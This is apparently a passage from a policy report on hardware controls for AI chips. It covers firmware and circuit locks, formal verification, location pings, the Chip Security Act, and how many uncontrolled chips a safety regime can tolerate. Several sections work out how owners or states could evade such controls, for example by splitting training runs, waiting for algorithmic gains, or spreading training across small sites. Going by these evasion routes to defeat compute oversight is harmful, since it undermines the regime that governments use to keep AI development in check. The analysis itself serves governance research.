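Most updates protect a device's owner from strangers, so the owner wants to install them, but the owner of an AI chip may want to exploit the flaw that an update fixes. If exploiting the flaw also disables the three-month deadline, the owner can ignore every later update. The update still protects the regime from owners who have not yet exploited the flaw, an effect much like that of revoking a disc player.

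Combining two locks could help. A regulator could grant licences only to chips verified to be running the corrected firmware, while Petrie's blocks enforced those licences in the hardware. An owner who broke the firmware would lose the use of the chip within days, unless he could also forge the evidence or defeat the blocks. A flaw in the blocks would be harder to repair than one in the firmware, because no update can change a circuit. As with the early Nintendo Switch, the maker could correct the design only in chips it had yet to make.

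Ansari considers sabotage of the supply chain a more serious threat from states than physical attacks on finished chips. A state with people inside a chip design company or factory could plant a hidden weakness in an entire production run. This might be very expensive to arrange, but every chip in the run would then be compromised before it was delivered.

Petrie proposes taking a sample of finished chips apart and comparing them with the approved design. If every chip has the weakness, examining one could reveal it, so the quality of the inspections matters more than their number. The inspectors would have to spot a small change among 80 billion transistors. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a demonstration of a backdoor hidden in a tiny part of a chip, and list better methods of finding such backdoors as a research problem.

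### What a formal proof removes

A proof can show that a program or circuit design always follows its specification. This would rule out many of the mistakes that cause class breaks in firmware, such as a licence check that some unexpected input can skip. A lock is well suited to proof because its specification can be short: do nothing unless the allowance is above zero, and raise the allowance only after receiving a valid licence.

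But someone still has to write the right specification. Suppose a rule forbids any training run above a certain number of operations. Ansari cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that BLOOM, an open language model, could in theory be trained in 58 smaller runs to evade such a limit. Each run could carry a valid proof of compliance, and the rule would still fail to prevent training above the limit.

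Broader rules are harder to specify. A reader commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that a program can come with a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions. Proving that it won't trigger an unknown bug in some server elsewhere on the internet would require a description of everything that might go wrong there. By the same reasoning, it might be possible to prove that a chip runs only licensed jobs, but nobody knows how to prove that a job will never help with a cyberattack. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the difficulty of specifying correct behaviour is fundamental, not merely practical.

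*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) focuses on the gap between a proof and a physical machine, using the Mars rover Perseverance as an example. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the landing software's code would not make the software fail, but they had no proof that a transistor wouldn't fail or that the rover would land safely. By one estimate Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would leave the other 80 per cent.

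Nobody was trying to break the Mars rover, whereas a chip's owner may attack the parts that the proof does not cover. Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. He concludes that guarantees about physical machines would require intensive, continuous inspection, which would create its own security risks because inspectors would need detailed access to the hardware.

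Omohundro replied that engineers can design new machines to be verifiable instead of having to verify existing ones. He also thinks physics is well enough understood to support formal models of hardware. He hopes to prove that adversaries "in a specified class" cannot break specified safety rules. This is a reasonable goal, but the proof would not cover an attacker whose abilities fall outside that class.

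In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro claim that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. Even if that is true of the mathematical model, a proof within the model does not rule out attacks that the model omits. Their list of unsolved problems includes a formal theory of compliant hardware and proofs that a device would detect every physically possible attack. So by their own account, the proof depends on physical security that nobody yet knows how to prove.

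A chip that ran only proof-carrying code would also be unpopular. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that powerful systems with such proofs would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify easily. Today's leading models are all neural networks, so the chip could not run them. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, likes verified software but thinks replacing generally capable AI with it would be uncompetitive. If that is right, a great many owners would have a reason to break their chips.

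### What exists in late 2026

Some of the hardware needed for such controls is already on sale. Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100 has keys fused into it at the factory, checks that its firmware carries Nvidia's signature, can attest to what it is running, and has counters that record how many operations it performs. But Nvidia designed the security features to protect customers who share a cloud service, and those features do not protect the chip against someone who has it on a laboratory bench. The counters are there to help engineers find faults, and Ansari considers them a weak basis for controls against a hostile owner.

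Cruder controls are closer to use. Software can estimate a chip's location by measuring how long the chip takes to answer trusted servers, since no signal travels faster than light. Ansari expects this to need engineering work but no basic research, and cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip from outside by measuring its power use. They also mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were working on trustworthy records of how a model was trained.

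None of the three main designs has been built. In April 2026 Ansari classed hardware off-switches and FlexHEG as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Ansari rated another mechanism, requiring several governments to sign before a training run could start, as speculative. Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* still presented provable contracts as a future possibility.

Making a chip that resists tampering by its owner is the hardest part. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-resistant hardware as an unsolved problem, and O'Gara and colleagues say much the same. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but warn that early versions may have to compromise on security.

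Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the new hardware into all the leading chips. Frontier developers would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop relying on older ones, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, the change would be complete between 2030 and late 2034. Firmware locks could arrive much sooner, but they are the controls that a single flaw is most likely to defeat everywhere at once.

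## How many AI chips without controls a safety regime can tolerate

Even if every manufacturer built controls into its next AI chip, the chips already in use would keep working without them, and nobody would have to bypass any controls to use them. A safety regime will therefore always have to tolerate some chips without controls, and how many it can tolerate depends on what it is trying to prevent.

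### Old chips, smuggled chips and outside makers

Most AI chips without controls are old ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 makers had sold AI chips equal in computing power to about 20 million H100s, with 12 to 16 million of that running in data centres. (A chip with twice the peak speed of an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents.) Most such estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which also doesn't subtract retired chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6 times over the year to mid-2026. If that rate held throughout 2026, the total would pass 50 million H100-equivalents by December.

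Governments would know where to find most of this computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The other 29 per cent, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, would be harder to find because it belongs to a much longer list of owners.

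Estimates of smuggling are far rougher. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Prosecutions cover only smugglers who get caught, but some cases are large. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet and not an ideal source, reports in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026) that American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with illegally moving servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China. At $30,000 per chip, that sum would buy at most 83,000 chips, and probably a good deal fewer, because servers contain other expensive parts.

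Some manufacturers may also refuse to take part. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, compared with Nvidia's 2.96 million, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. But Huawei keeps adding chips every quarter, whereas the stock of old Nvidia chips would stop growing once Nvidia added controls. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or chips they used abroad, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*.

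### Replacing the old stock

Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that is a little slower than Petrie and Aarne's. In their estimate, leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and chips with those controls would take another four years to become widespread. If the firms started at the end of 2026, these chips would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

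Meanwhile, chipmakers would keep selling chips without controls, so O'Gara and colleagues warn that a delay makes the eventual problem larger. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world had about 20 million AI chips in August 2026 and was on pace for 200 million by the end of 2028. If that is right and development takes two years, there will be about ten times as many uncontrolled chips as in August 2026 when the first controlled one leaves the factory.

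*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the uncontrolled share of the world's computing power will fall as new chips with controls spread. If total computing power triples every year after the switch, old chips will provide a third of it after one year, a ninth after two and a twenty-seventh after three. This is reassuring if the regime only needs law-abiding developers to stay well ahead of everyone else. But a secret training project needs a certain number of chips, whatever their share of the world's supply, and the old chips will all still exist.

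Old chips wear out, though Epoch AI notes that people disagree about how many years they last. Since buyers prefer devices without restrictions, owners may also keep old chips without controls running longer than they otherwise would.

A government that needed to act quickly could add controls to existing servers. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a part such as the network card with one that enforces the rules, but an attacker may be able to separate an added part from the chip more easily than a built-in one. A government could also buy back the old chips, though the owners it worried about most would be the least likely to sell. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) puts the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion, or $30,000 each. That is roughly an eighth of what the industry was on course to spend on AI chips and data centres in 2026, so a group of rich governments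 could afford it.

### Location checks and the American bills

In early December 2026 the United States was close to passing a law against chip smuggling. Congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

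The strictest form of tracking is a ping, which times a chip's signed reply to a server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Delaying the reply can only make the chip look further away, so a chip in Beijing can't pass for one in Texas unless someone copies its key. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough to cover the world.

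The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives had told Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that of course they could track the chips. Nvidia then announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to run software that can track the chips. This leaves little doubt that tracking works when the owner cooperates.

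Owners who don't cooperate are harder to deal with. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticised the version that a House committee passed in March because it let the Commerce Department choose "periodic" audits instead of pings and did not require the audits to be unannounced. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is a good one, since an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips. That version also gave the department up to a year to impose the rules.

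The Act targets smuggling and does little about the other unenforced chips. It doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the stock is, and it doesn't limit what any chip may compute. Two companion bills would limit China's supply. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict the equipment that Chinese firms need to make their own chips.

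A tracking law could still help a later safety regime because it would show how many chips had stopped responding. Nobody can now say whether that number is 10,000 or 500,000.

### A cap on frontier training

Suppose the regime has a fairly modest aim, which is to stop anyone from secretly training a model on the scale of the largest ones of 2025. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, about 40 per cent of its advertised peak in 16-bit arithmetic. The run therefore needs

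5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds,

or about 40,000 chip-years. An owner of 1,000 unenforced chips would need 40 years, so the regime could ignore a good many stray chips, just as it could ignore a good many broken ones.

Forty thousand chips are only 0.2 per cent of the stock of 20 million, so the regime has to keep track of all but one in 500. A project that gathered all 140,000 smuggled chips in Grunewald and Fist's median estimate could finish the run in under four months, though those chips probably went to many different buyers. Huawei's output from a single quarter could, in theory, do it in about the same time. A regime that leaves out a country with its own chip industry therefore can't enforce this cap, however well it manages the chips it does control.

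### If the algorithms improve

The requirement of 40,000 chip-years will fall, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. If it falls by a factor of three a year, it will be about 1,500 chip-years after three years. If it falls by a factor of six a year, it will be about 180.

An owner of 1,000 chips would therefore finish sooner by delaying training than by starting now, which would take 40 years. If training efficiency triples each year, the fastest plan is to wait about three years and five months and then train for 11 months, finishing in 4.3 years. If it grows sixfold each year, the fastest plan takes just under three years.

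If the authorities tighten the regime enough to cut the number of unenforced chips tenfold, from 1,000 to 100, they delay the owner's finishing date by only log 10 ÷ log g years, where g is the factor of yearly improvement. That is 2.1 years when g is three and 1.3 years when g is six. Similarly, stopping 999 out of 1,000 film leaks gained a publisher only ten doublings. Assuming that the dangerous model would be ten times the size of Grok 4 also adds only 2.1 or 1.3 years.

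Nobody knows the true rate very well. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The range was five to 14 months. After three years, a five-month halving time would bring the requirement down to about 270 chip-years, and a 14-month halving time to about 6,700. The estimate also covered only the main stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and developers have since made large gains in the later stages.

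Some evidence suggests that a hidden project would progress more slowly than these sums assume. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the gains depended on scale, so the largest training runs benefited greatly while small models improved much more slowly than people had thought. A hidden project would be small, and if the best new methods only help with 100,000 chips, a project with 1,000 will not triple its efficiency each year. The regime may then have considerably more time.

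### A ban on any dangerous use

A regime can tolerate far fewer chips without controls if it is trying to stop people from using a dangerous model that already exists. If the model's weights have escaped, one server with eight chips may be enough to run it, so one missing server can defeat the regime, just as one leaked disc defeats a studio's copy protection. The stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 2.5 million such servers, and no plausible registry, inspection or buyback would find them all.

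In an intermediate case, a single copy of the model does limited harm but 10,000 copies working together could do a great deal. The regime could then tolerate a few stray servers, but it shouldn't count them by their chips' peak speed, which is a poor guide to how many copies of a model a chip can serve. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, cites Epoch AI's calculation that one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can run as much agent work as eight of its older H200s, a much bigger advantage than its peak speed implies. When Epoch AI tested this on a real model, the GB300 produced about half its calculated output. A regulator who counted H100-equivalents would seriously underestimate what a small stock of recent chips can do.

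### What thresholds have people proposed?

Governments have so far set thresholds for reporting rather than control, and the thresholds are high. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes at least 50,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or about 800 chip-years on the assumptions used above.

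Designers of hardware controls have mostly avoided saying how many uncontrolled chips a regime can tolerate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a regime must decide which clusters of such chips to watch and which to ban. It leaves the hardest part, choosing the figures, to future negotiators, on the reasonable grounds that the figures depend on the regime's goals and the technology of the time.

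Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless governments halt its development, set the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would put every cluster above that size under international monitoring. It would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require developers to declare runs above 10²².

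The cluster threshold of 16 H100s, which cost about half a million dollars, exempts ordinary people with gaming computers while still making secret training slow. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the ban's limit of 10²⁴ operations. They could reach 10²², where the declaration rule applies, in 18 days, so that rule would be much harder to enforce on small clusters than the ban.

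The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training, because algorithmic progress would otherwise force the thresholds to keep falling. This makes the treaty more coherent but much more intrusive, since governments would have to police ideas as well as chips, and ideas spread at least as easily as songs.

### Training across many small sites

A cheat might keep each cluster below the threshold and connect many of them. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, which requires extremely fast links within a single building. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before combining it with the others. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, across continents and at ordinary internet speeds.

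Memory limits how small the sites can be. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes of memory for every parameter, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s can therefore hold a model of at most 80 billion parameters, and a trillion-parameter model needs about 200 chips at each site. Workarounds exist, but they make training slower.

The connections between sites are less of an obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, an 80-billion-parameter model takes about 21 minutes to send over a one-gigabit line, which is tolerable if the sites only combine their work a few times a day. American officials once asked for comments on a rule that would limit chips to sending one gigabyte a second outside an approved group. A chip within that limit could send the same model in under three minutes. Ansari notes that nobody has published an analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training without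 stopping legitimate scientific computing.

A hundred sites with 16 chips each would have 1,600 chips. In a year they could supply only 4% of a 40,000 chip-year requirement, but if algorithms improve threefold a year, the requirement would fall to about 1,500 chip-years in three years, and a one-year run would then be enough. Some of the computation would be wasted, and no one has shown that such a scattered network could produce a frontier model, but it would be rash for a regime to assume that it couldn't.

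### Finding a hidden cluster

Large clusters are hard to hide because they are expensive and use a lot of electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses roughly twice the rated power of its chips. The table shows how many chips are needed to train a model like Grok 4 in a year, with the treaty's 16 chips for comparison.

| | Chips | Price at $30,000 each | Electricity |
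|---|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2025 | 40,000 | $1.2 billion | 56 megawatts |
| Three years later, improving 3 times a year | 1,500 | $45 million | 2.1 megawatts |
| Three years later, improving 6 times a year | 180 | $5.4 million | 0.25 megawatts |
| The draft treaty's threshold | 16 | $480,000 | 0.02 megawatts |

A power company would almost certainly notice a new customer using 56 megawatts, and a seller would remember an order for 40,000 chips. But a university might order 180 chips, and the quarter of a megawatt they draw could go unnoticed in a medium-sized factory's electricity use. Algorithmic progress therefore weakens the regime in two ways, because a hidden project needs fewer chips and its smaller cluster is harder to find.

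Outsiders can already locate many of the big sites. *AI data centers*, from the small research institute Epoch AI, uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Its database leaves out more than half of the world's capacity, even though most owners aren't trying to hide their sites.

Software might be able to recognise AI training from a building's power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a test in which it was 95 per cent accurate, but the users in that test were cooperating. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose 10,000 sites do legitimate heavy computing, ten more are training secretly, and the software is wrong about 5 per cent of each group. It would flag about 500 innocent sites and nine or ten guilty ones. Inspectors could visit about 510 sites, so the method may still be worth having,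 but a cheat who disguised the power use would make it less accurate by an unknown amount.

People are a more promising source of information. The more people work on a secret project, the more likely it is that at least one will report it, just as a film sold to more customers is more likely to be copied by one of them. If a project employs 100 people and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 87 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a project of ten people. Splitting the chips between many sites reduces the electricity used at each one, but it brings in more landlords, electricians and guards who might talk. People are much less likely to inform on a secret project if it belongs to a government that imprisons informants.

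### Does a tolerable number remain?

Optimists can accept all of this and still think a regime is worth having. Most chips belong to a few companies that governments can inspect, and near-frontier AI still takes thousands of chips. A small hidden project would probably be years behind the lawful ones, and the regime could use those years to prepare. On this view, a few thousand stray chips are a nuisance the regime can tolerate, as pirate satellite cards were in the years when the operators were winning.

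On the pessimistic view, the number of uncontrolled chips a regime can tolerate falls every year until it reaches a single server's worth. Old chips wear out over several years, while the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability may fall to a third in one year. The pool of uncontrolled chips would have to shrink as quickly to keep the danger constant, and no current plan would shrink it nearly that fast. The pool would not start shrinking until makers stopped selling uncontrolled chips.

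The disagreement is mostly about how quickly the computation needed to train a model of a given ability is falling for small teams. Researchers could measure this by picking a level of ability that worries them, such as carrying out a particular kind of cyberattack, and finding the least computation a competent team with 1,000 chips needs to reach it. Repeating the test every year would show how quickly that amount falls. Prices and benchmark scores from the largest developers don't show this, because those developers have 100,000 chips or more and their gains may not carry over to a small team. The test teams would also have to train from scratch, since training on a stronger model's answers could make the task look much easier than it would be for a team without access to one.

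If the requirement halves every 14 months, the patient owner of 1,000 chips needs about seven years. Aarne and colleagues' estimate implies that building controls and spreading them through the market would take 5.5 to eight years, so the owner could finish at about the same time. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the owner finishes in 4.3 years, before the controls are in place even on the fastest schedule. The regime would then depend on finding the 1,000 chips, so it also needs a count of the missing chips.
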